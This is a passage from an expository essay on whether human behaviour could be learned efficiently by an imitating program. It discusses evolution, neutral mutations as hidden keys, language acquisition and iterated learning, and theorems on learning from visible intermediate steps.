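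A simplified version, in which the toolbox must always be right, shows why the problem is hard. Suppose every village on a map must either have a clinic or be next to a village that does. Deciding whether k clinics are enough is NP-hard. In the toolbox version of this problem, each village becomes a situation whose events are that village and its neighbours, and action A is correct in all of these situations. One more situation has no events, and action B is correct there. The rule "if event 5 or event 9 occurs, do A; otherwise do B" is right everywhere only if clinics in villages 5 and 9 would serve every village. Finding a perfect rule with k checks therefore means solving the clinic problem.

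Rich and colleagues show that the problem stays hard under two assumptions that might seem to make it easier. The first is that a good toolbox always exists. An efficient method for environments that have one could be run on any environment, and checking its answer would then reveal whether a good toolbox existed. The second is that the environment changes slowly, by one event, action or situation at a time. If adapting to each small change were easy, one could solve the original problem by building up any environment piece by piece. A small change in the environment can require rebuilding the whole toolbox, so improvement by small steps can get stuck.

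The obvious reply is that evolution dealt only with particular environments, not all possible ones, and these may have been easy. Guerzhoy makes the same kind of objection to the AI-by-Learning theorem. Rich and colleagues accept that the hard cases may come from unusual combinations of features, but they ask defenders of the toolbox to say which features of real environments rule those cases out. They also reject an appeal to luck, because although a fair coin could land tails 100 times in a row, chance would be a poor explanation of that result.

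The replay argument works only if the search succeeds dependably, and the reply doesn't show that it does. If selection succeeded by luck, an imitator can't count on the same luck.

### A key costs nothing

The main gap in the evolutionary argument is that selection doesn't determine everything in a genome. In Valiant's model, when no mutant is better, a neutral one can take over at random. Real genomes also change this way.

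Motoo Kimura, a geneticist, worked out in the 1960s how quickly such accidents spread. A population of N people has 2N copies of the genome. If each copy acquires u new neutral mutations per generation, 2Nu arise in total. Each has a chance of 1/(2N) of eventually spreading to everyone. The number that become universal per generation is therefore

2Nu × 1/(2N) = u,

whatever the size of the population. In humans u is about 35, if nearly all new mutations are neutral. Counting one random bit for each, the species accumulates enough shared accidents for a 256-bit key about every eight generations.

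Everyone would share this key, so it is the kind that would matter most for a judgement common to the species. Accidents that don't spread to everyone could give individuals their own keys. Anything evolution is likely to produce has low computational depth, but that doesn't rule out keys, since random keys have low depth too.

A key can only control a choice between responses that are equally good for fitness. If one response is better, selection acts on mutations that change the response. So chance could determine which of two equally safe places an animal sleeps in, but not whether it runs from a fire.

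Random bits also do not make behavior hard to learn by themselves. Some process has to combine them with each new situation in a way that hides them. If a neutral mutation only makes people slightly fonder of sweet food, a learner will soon detect the effect. For responses to be hard to learn, they must depend on many hidden bits at once, and responses to similar situations must depend on unrelated bits.

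This machinery can be simple, as Blocki's password scheme suggests. A brain that retrieved a few arbitrary memories in each situation and combined them exactly could do something similar by accident. But animals generally respond alike to similar situations, and a brain that didn't would lose the benefit of its experience. Selection therefore works against such machinery when the responses affect fitness, and doesn't preserve it against further mutations when they don't.

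### A short genome can still hold a key

One might hope that the genome is too small to hide anything. Shuvaev and colleagues put its capacity at about 10⁹ bits, while listing the connections of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist and co-author of the paper, named this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* in 2019. The genome can't list every connection, so it must contain rules for wiring a brain. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. The worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem. Its genome holds about 2 × 10⁸ bits, and a full table of the possible connections among its 302 nerve cells takes only about 90,000 bits.

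Shuvaev and colleagues tested how far a network can be compressed in this way. They trained an artificial network with about 636,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy. A second, much smaller network stood in for the genome. Given the labels of any two cells in the large network, it returned the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network and fitting the small one to it. With fewer than 2,000 numbers, a 322-fold compression, the small network could generate a large one that recognised 94 per cent of digits before any training of its own. At 1,038-fold compression, the generated network recognised 79 per cent.

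A short description limits how much data a learner needs. By the counting argument in the first section, about 14 billion examples would be enough to identify a 10⁹-bit program to within 5 per cent error, while a 10¹⁵-bit program would need about 14 million billion. The smaller figure applies to innate behaviour, or to learned behaviour if each example includes the person's past experience.

The bottleneck does not limit the computing time in the same way. A 256-bit key takes up only 128 of the genome's letters, and the program that uses it can also be short, but finding the key by trial would take up to 10⁷⁷ attempts. The compression experiments don't test this, because a network can learn to recognise digits from examples.

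The genome is too small to contain a separate arbitrary response for each of a trillion situations. If people had that many innate responses with no pattern a learner could find, the genome would have to generate them from a much shorter string, as a pseudorandom function does.

### When it pays to be unpredictable

Selection could favour the machinery directly if unpredictable organisms did better. In 1970 the biologists D. A. Humphries and P. M. Driver called the erratic zigzags of fleeing prey *protean*, after Proteus, the Greek god who changed shape to avoid capture. Miller's *Protean Primates* extends the idea to social life. When primates can predict and manipulate each other, those that are hard to predict have an advantage, much as players who randomise do in many competitive games.

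The evidence that erratic escape helps is mixed. *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference* measures the entropy of rodents' escape paths and finds that jerboas, which hop on two legs, are significantly less predictable than four-legged rodents in the same habitat. But in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* (Szopa-Comley and Ioannou, 2022), where fish hunted robotic prey, prey that fled in random directions gained no clear benefit over prey that always fled in the same direction, because the fish adjusted their behaviour. Many prey also favour several particular directions, which depend on the geometry of the attack, according to *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*.

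An animal that flees erratically doesn't need a key, because it never has to repeat its zigzag and noise in its nerves is enough. An imitator can replace that noise with coin tosses, and no judge could tell the difference.

Selection also favors unpredictability only to the extent that it hinders actual predators. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* describes a virtual-reality study in which people tracked moving prey with their heads. Spirals and other complex but mathematically predictable paths were enough to impair the hunters. A pseudorandom function has to defeat every efficient test, and selection does not push prey to meet that standard when simpler paths are enough.

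The markings on birds' eggs come closer to a key, because they have to be repeatable to work as a signature. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and a host that fails to spot the impostor usually loses its own brood. Stoddard, Kilner and Town (2014), in *Pattern recognition algorithm reveals how birds evolve individual egg pattern signatures*, used a computer-vision program to compare the markings on hosts' eggs and found that many hosts had evolved recognisable individual patterns. In theory, a good signature should be complex, the same on all of a female's eggs, and different from other females'. The hosts' signatures often worked without one or more of these features.

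The defence can succeed against a nearly perfect forger. *When perfection isn't enough* compares the eggs of African cuckoos with those of their hosts, fork-tailed drongos. The average cuckoo egg differs from the average drongo egg by 0.12 of a just-noticeable difference in colour and 0.56 in brightness, so a drongo shouldn't be able to tell them apart. But each female drongo lays eggs with her own pattern, and a cuckoo's egg has to match the eggs in the nest where it is laid.

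In *Repeatable randomness invariant properties and the design of biological signatures*, Dixit (2023) compares such signatures to passwords, which shows how much they differ from pseudorandom functions. A password is a single fixed answer. If hosts could distinguish 1,000 patterns, a cuckoo egg with a random pattern would match one nest in 1,000 on average, but anyone who had seen one egg from a clutch could predict the rest. The signature is secure because the cuckoo can't change its egg to match the nest, not because the pattern is hard to learn. By contrast, seeing a pseudorandom function's outputs on some inputs doesn't help an efficient learner predict its outputs on others.

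Selection would favour something like that only if organisms had to answer many new challenges consistently, while rivals recorded the answers and were good at finding patterns in them. Human social life might occasionally be like this. But if it had often been, people should be better at being unpredictable, and Shannon's simple machine would have had a harder time beating them.

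## What development and cultural transmission would have to guarantee

People don't inherit Finnish, long division or queuing. They learn them from other people, and each generation has to learn them again. This suggests a better argument for learnability than the ones from bounded brains and from evolution. Almost any child learns the language of the surrounding adults within a few years, from a limited number of examples and with a brain as bounded as anyone's. So efficient learners of human languages exist, since children are such learners. The same goes for manners, crafts and anything else that children regularly acquire.

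The argument also concerns a family of processes, as the definition of learning requires. A newborn could grow up speaking any of about 7,000 languages, so knowledge of the particular language it learns can't be innate.

But the argument shows only that some efficient learner exists. An outsider, such as a computer program given what children hear, might lack something that all children have.

### A key that every child shares

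Suppose that every human brain contained the same 256-bit key from birth, and that a pseudorandom function with this key determined which sentences sound right. The function would take as input a sentence and 20 yes-or-no settings that differ between languages, and it would accept about half of all sentences. To learn a language, a child would only have to find the settings. There are about a million combinations, and a wrong one would have only a one-in-two chance of accepting each sentence the child hears. After 40 sentences, the chance that any wrong combination still fitted them all would be about one in a million. A program without the key could listen to every conversation on Earth and still judge new sentences no better than chance.

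In this imaginary world, the conclusion of the argument from children is true, because a program with the key written into it would learn every human language efficiently. But nobody could work out that program from what people say. Researchers would have to look for the key in brains or genomes.

Nobody has found any sign of such a key, and natural selection is unlikely to favor one. Still, building a learner, rather than just knowing that one exists, requires some assumption about the biases that children bring to the task.

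Children may also get better evidence than the outsider. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, note that a child hears sentences in a situation and can interact with its caregivers. A program that reads transcripts misses the pointing, the tone of voice and events such as someone handing the child a biscuit after saying "biscuit".

### Grammar as a test case

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can master certain classes of languages from example sentences alone, and linguists have argued since then about what children must bring to language. In Gold's model, the learner hears sentences one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct grammar for good.

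Laughter can illustrate the problem with a set of toy languages. One language allows laughs of at most two syllables, another at most three, and so on, while one allows laughs of any length. If the true language has no limit, a learner who always takes the longest laugh heard so far as the limit will never settle on an answer. A learner who at some point guesses that there is no limit may be wrong, and cannot discover the mistake by hearing more laughs. Many linguists concluded from results like this that children must start with narrow innate constraints on what a language can be.

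Clark and Lappin object that Gold's learner faces an opponent who chooses the order of the sentences and can hold back the important ones indefinitely. If sentences arrive at random, with stable frequencies, a learner can also draw conclusions from what it never hears. Chater and Vitányi's 2007 paper *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language* proved a strong version of this for an ideal learner that looks for the shortest computer program able to reproduce everything it has heard.

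Suppose a permissive grammar allows "don't giggle me" and gives sentences of that kind a probability of 1 in 1,000. A stricter grammar forbids them with an extra 10-bit clause. Each ordinary sentence takes log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.0014, more bits to encode under the permissive grammar, because that grammar reserves some probability for sentences that never occur. After about 7,000 sentences, the strict grammar gives the shorter total description, and the learner switches to it without anyone correcting a mistake.

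Chater and Vitányi assume only that some computer program, fed with coin tosses, produced the sentences. Their learner uses Solomonoff's universal distribution without a time limit. Given enough text, it learns to predict what comes next, to judge which sentences are grammatical, and to continue a conversation in a way that is very probably indistinguishable from a real one. Chater and Vitányi stress that this doesn't show children can do the same, because the learner makes calculations that no computer can carry out and has unlimited data. Their theorem shows that the sentences contain enough information to learn from, but so do examples of parity with noise.

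Clark and Lappin think the real obstacle to learning a grammar is computation rather than missing evidence. The cryptographic results of Kearns and Valiant apply even to finite automata, whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states they are in. Grammars for human languages are more complicated than finite automata.

Efficient learners exist for some classes of grammar, and according to Clark and Lappin nearly all of them define their categories by something observable in the sentences. One such learner treats two phrases as interchangeable once it has seen both in the same surroundings. From "the cat slept", "the dog slept" and "I fed the cat", it infers that "I fed the dog" is also a sentence. The rule is too crude for English, because it would derive "a here child" from "she is happy", "she is here" and "a happy child". But the learner succeeds on every language that obeys the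 rule, including some with unlimited nesting.

This learner contains no list of the languages it can learn. In general, no program can decide whether a given grammar obeys the rule. Clark and Lappin use the example to argue that even if children can learn only certain languages, it doesn't follow that they know in advance which languages are possible. The limits could be a side effect of a general learning method. If children use a general method that looks for observable patterns, an outsider can use it too, without having to find a key.

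Language models now provide more direct evidence. They don't have a child's innate biases, yet they write grammatical sentences in dozens of languages, which would be impossible if grammar depended on the kind of hidden key I imagined above. But they need far more text. A child who hears 15,000 words a day for ten years hears about 55 million, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, some 200,000 times as much. The child's biases or richer surroundings may account for much of this difference. An outsider who lacks a bias that saves data can still succeed by collecting more.

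### Languages adapt to their learners

Children also have an advantage because earlier children shaped the language they are learning. Those children made the same first guesses, so the guesses are often right. Each generation learns from the previous one's output, a process known as *iterated learning*. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes how forms that are easy to acquire, easy to produce or useful tend to spread and replace the others. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 2008 that this explains why children seem so well prepared for language. Languages change much faster than genes, so languages have adapted to the brain more than the brain has adapted to them.

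Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith tested the idea in 2008 with an invented language for 27 moving pictures. The pictures combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement, and each had a random made-up name. The first participant studied 14 of the names and then named all 27 pictures. Those answers became the language for the next participant, who again saw only about half of it, and so on through ten people. They ran four such chains in each of two experiments.

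The languages became easier to learn as they passed down the chains. In the first experiment this was partly because they lost words, and in one chain a single word came to cover everything that moved sideways. In the second, the experimenters removed ambiguous names from the training material, and names with meaningful parts appeared. In one chain the beginning of a name came to indicate the colour and the ending the movement. No participant set out to design this. Names with no pattern can't survive such a chain, because each participant has to guess the 13 they haven't seen.

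The preference for patterns need not be specific to language. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, found that language-like regularities also emerge when people only try to remember meaningless sequences. According to *The language faculty that wasn't*, each participant memorised 15 strings of consonants and then had to recall 15 distinct strings, which the next participant in a chain of ten memorised in turn. The researchers changed the letters between participants, so only the structure of the strings could carry over. An outsider can measure memory limits like these.

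In 2007 Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out where a chain of learners ends up if each one follows the rules of probability. Each learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each language before hearing anything, and updates it on what the teacher says. Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior of 80 per cent. Each learner hears one sentence, which matches the teacher's language nine times in ten. A learner who hears an A sentence then gives A 97 per cent, while one who hears a B sentence gives A 31 per cent.

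If learners adopt each language with these probabilities, a chain that starts with B has a 37 per cent chance of speaking A after one generation, 57 per cent after two and 77 per cent after five. After ten, the chance is 80 per cent, which is the prior probability of A, and it would reach that value whichever language the chain started with. If learners instead always adopt the more probable language, the chain ends up spending half its time with each. If, in addition, the sentences indicated the right language only 75 per cent of the time, every learner would adopt A whatever they heard.

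A language that has passed through many human learners will fit human learners but need not fit others. If all human brains shared a key, transmission could favour languages that used the key, just as it favours regular endings. Transmission therefore helps a non-human learner only if that learner can acquire the human prior.

Transmission does get rid of keys that learners don't share. Suppose the founder of a community chose the word for each thing by applying a pseudorandom function to its meaning, with a key that only the founder knew. The founder's children could memorise the words they heard but couldn't predict any others, so they would make up their own words for everything else, and the function would be gone within a generation. A key can last only if every learner has it from the start or teachers pass it on.

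Simple parts of the prior are also easy to estimate. If each language family has drifted towards the prior independently, the world's languages are a sample from it. With 400 independent families, an outsider could estimate how often a feature such as verb-before-object order occurs, with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Such estimates would not help an outsider learn a prior that depended pseudorandomly on a key.

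### When the steps are visible

Teachers often show how they reached an answer. Guerzhoy suggested that records of people's intermediate steps might make their behaviour easier to learn, and theorists who study language models have proved a precise version of this idea.

In parity with noise, each example is a random string and a report, sometimes false, of whether the string has an odd or even number of 1s in a secret set of positions. For 512-bit strings, no known efficient learner can find the secret set from these final reports alone. Suppose a teacher also works through each string from left to right and writes down after each position whether the running total is odd or even. Wherever the string has a 1, the total switches between odd and even if that position is in the secret set and stays the same if it isn't. Each random string settles about half of the positions, and after 20 strings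 the chance that at least one position remains unsettled is about 1 in 2,000. The learner doesn't have to search, and it can ignore the final reports, so errors in them no longer matter.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that something similar works for every efficient procedure. Any such procedure breaks down into a sequence of weighted votes, each computed from the input and the results of earlier votes. A single weighted vote is easy to learn from examples, so a learner that sees the result of every vote can learn each one separately. To keep the error of the whole chain below ε over T steps, it learns each step to within ε/T, which takes only polynomially more examples.

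But someone has to write the steps down. Malach calls the number of steps needed the *length complexity* of a task. For parity it can be much lower than 512. The teacher can count how many of the selected bits are 1 and write the count in binary, starting with the most significant digit. Each digit is a weighted vote of the input and the digits already written, and the last digit is the parity. Counts up to 512 take ten digits.

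Malach's learner needs more examples for longer procedures, because it learns a separate rule for each step. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, avoid this by assuming that the same rule produces every step. They represent the procedure as a Turing machine, whose rule is a table. An entry might be "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". A learner that sees every step can copy each entry the first time the machine uses it.

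The table of a machine with 100 states has 300 entries, each with 600 possible values, so there are 600³⁰⁰ possible tables. By the counting argument in the first section, about 38,000 worked examples are enough for a 5 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence. This number does not depend on how long the machine runs.

The same number of final answers would also contain enough information to find a good table, but the search could be infeasible. Joshi and colleagues prove this for a simpler rule, a single weighted vote on the most recent bits, applied repeatedly. A learner that sees every step can find suitable weights in polynomial time, using a standard method for solving sets of inequalities. If only the answers are visible, no efficient learner can reliably do much better than guessing, provided that shallow networks of threshold gates are as hard to learn as cryptographers believe.

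Seeing the intermediate steps can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, as well as the computation. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, consider any family of yes-or-no rules that can be learned from a limited number of examples. If the learner sees the steps, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how many steps there are. If it sees only the final answers, the number of examples can grow with the number of steps at almost any rate up to linear.

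Schools do something similar when they teach times tables before long multiplication. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, argues that a learner can master any efficiently computable function if it gets training examples for each of the simple functions that make up the larger one. Malach also trained a simple network on four-digit multiplications with all the working written out. It got 96.9 per cent of new products exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3 per cent for GPT-4, a far larger general-purpose model of the time. The comparison favours the small network, which was trained only on this task and saw 100 million worked examples.

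Visible steps would also break the password schemes from the section on mental computation. If Blocki worked out his passwords aloud, naming the digit for each picture, an eavesdropper could learn the whole table from about 100 answers on average, without any searching. The elimination attack, which uses only the final answers, needs around a million of them.

However, the theorems require all of the steps. Most of the steps between a situation and a person's response take place inside nerve cells, and people can't report them. After reviewing many experiments, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded in 1977 that people often don't even know what influenced their choices and give plausible explanations instead. People can therefore show the steps of written arithmetic, recipes and proofs, but not the steps behind the feeling that a sentence sounds odd. Children must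 acquire that feeling without seeing the steps.

### Chosen examples and questions

A teacher who doesn't show any steps can still help by choosing examples. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* that, if one-way functions exist, an efficient learner can master some families from a suitable selection of examples but not from examples typical of the situations it will later face.

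The construction starts with pseudorandom functions that have 128-bit keys and changes their answers to 128 special questions, so that the answer to the nth special question is the nth bit of the key. A learner given random questions will practically never meet a special one, since there are 2¹²⁸ questions in all, and will learn nothing useful. A learner given only special questions, drawn at random, will have seen them all after about 700 draws on average. It then has the whole key and can compute the function everywhere.

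Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that this example relies on a few very informative questions, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist. Childhood might be one. Parents speak to small children in short sentences about things in plain view, and adults rarely speak to each other like that. If children learn something from this speech that is hard to learn from ordinary conversation, an imitator trained on adult behaviour could fail where a child succeeds.

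Learners can also ask questions. In 2023 Sham Kakade, Gaurav Mahajan and colleagues showed that this helps with hidden Markov models, which are too hard to learn in general from observed sequences alone. Their learner can choose the beginning of a sequence and ask how the process would continue. If it gets the exact probabilities of the continuations, it can learn any hidden Markov model efficiently. If it gets only random samples of continuations, the resources it needs depend on a property of the model that they call its fidelity.

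Parity with noise shows why such questions help. Someone attacking Hopper and Blum's login can test one position of the secret by sending the same string 21 times. Doing this for every position of a 512-bit secret would take 10,752 reports and recover the whole secret more than 99 per cent of the time.

This doesn't work on pseudorandom functions, which stay unpredictable even when the observer chooses every question. It also requires a process that can start from the same state 21 times. People remember earlier questions, so their state has changed slightly by the 21st. An imitator could ask 21 people instead, but would only learn what they have in common.

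### Chance in the growing brain

Even identical twins who grow up together have different brains, because chance affects how nerve cells grow and connect. Every person therefore has a hidden state that nobody else shares and nobody has recorded. Whether this makes a person's behaviour hard to learn depends on how these chance differences affect it.

Later learning sometimes compensates for differences in wiring. In 2013 Sophie Caron, Richard Axel and colleagues studied a part of the fruit fly's brain that learns about smells. Each cell there takes input from about seven of some 50 smell channels, and the researchers found no pattern in which channels a cell receives. A full description of the wiring for 2,000 such cells would take around 80,000 bits, far more than a typical cryptographic key. But experience adjusts the connections from these cells to the rest of the brain, so flies with different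 wiring can learn to avoid the same smell.

Other accidents show directly in behaviour. Gerit Linneweber, Bassem Hassan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a group of visual cells in fruit flies is wired differently on the left and right sides of the brain, by an amount that varies from fly to fly and isn't inherited. Flies with more asymmetric wiring were better at keeping a heading towards an object. An imitator could estimate the asymmetry by watching the fly walk.

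As with neutral mutations, accidents make a person hard to learn only if many of them combine in each response. Suppose chance gives someone 1,000 yes-or-no quirks. If each quirk determines the response to one kind of situation, an imitator learns it the first time that kind comes up, and the unseen quirks affect only rare situations. But if every response depends on whether the number of yeses among several hundred quirks is odd or even, with occasional random errors, an efficient imitator may learn nothing however long it watches. Even then, the quirks would matter only to a judge who knew this person.

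Agreement between speakers also limits how much such accidents can matter. If accidents that differ between speakers decided a fraction p of each speaker's yes-or-no judgements, as if by coin toss, two speakers would disagree on at least p/2 of the sentences they judged. So if speakers agree on 90 per cent of sentences, these accidents decide at most 20 per cent of each speaker's judgements.

### Assumptions that would be enough

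An imitator could in principle copy the way children learn by running a child's learning method on a record of a child's experience and choosing the accidents of development at random. The result would behave like someone who might have grown up in the child's community. Under the previous section's assumptions about computing speed, simulating 18 years would take about a week, while replaying human evolution would take three billion years.

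The table lists assumptions that would make this work.

| Assumption | Behaviour it covers | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Children acquire the behaviour efficiently, from experience that the imitator can also get | Language, manners, skills and whatever else each generation learns afresh | Lessons or sensations missing from the record, or a private secret such as Blocki's table |
| The imitator knows the biases that children start with, or can find them efficiently | Judgements that people share but that experience alone doesn't determine | A key common to all human brains |
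| Accidents of development show separately in behaviour, or make no difference to the judge | Differences between individuals | Many accidents that jointly decide each response |

An imitator that only has to pass for a member of the community doesn't need the assumption about accidents. To imitate one particular person, it needs that assumption and enough data about that person.

The assumption about experience is mostly a practical matter. Researchers could record more of what children see and hear, though recording even one childhood completely would be a huge undertaking. The assumption is also plainly false for some behaviour, since people can memorise secrets on purpose.

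The assumption about biases is harder to check. The imitator doesn't need the biases that children actually have, because any that produce the same behaviour will do. For grammar, the success of language models suggests that the imitator can find good enough biases from text alone. In other areas, researchers can measure biases with transmission chains, which drift towards what participants find easy, or look for them in brains and genomes. If a shared key did exist, people would agree with one another on some kind of judgement far more than programs agreed with them, however much data the programs had.
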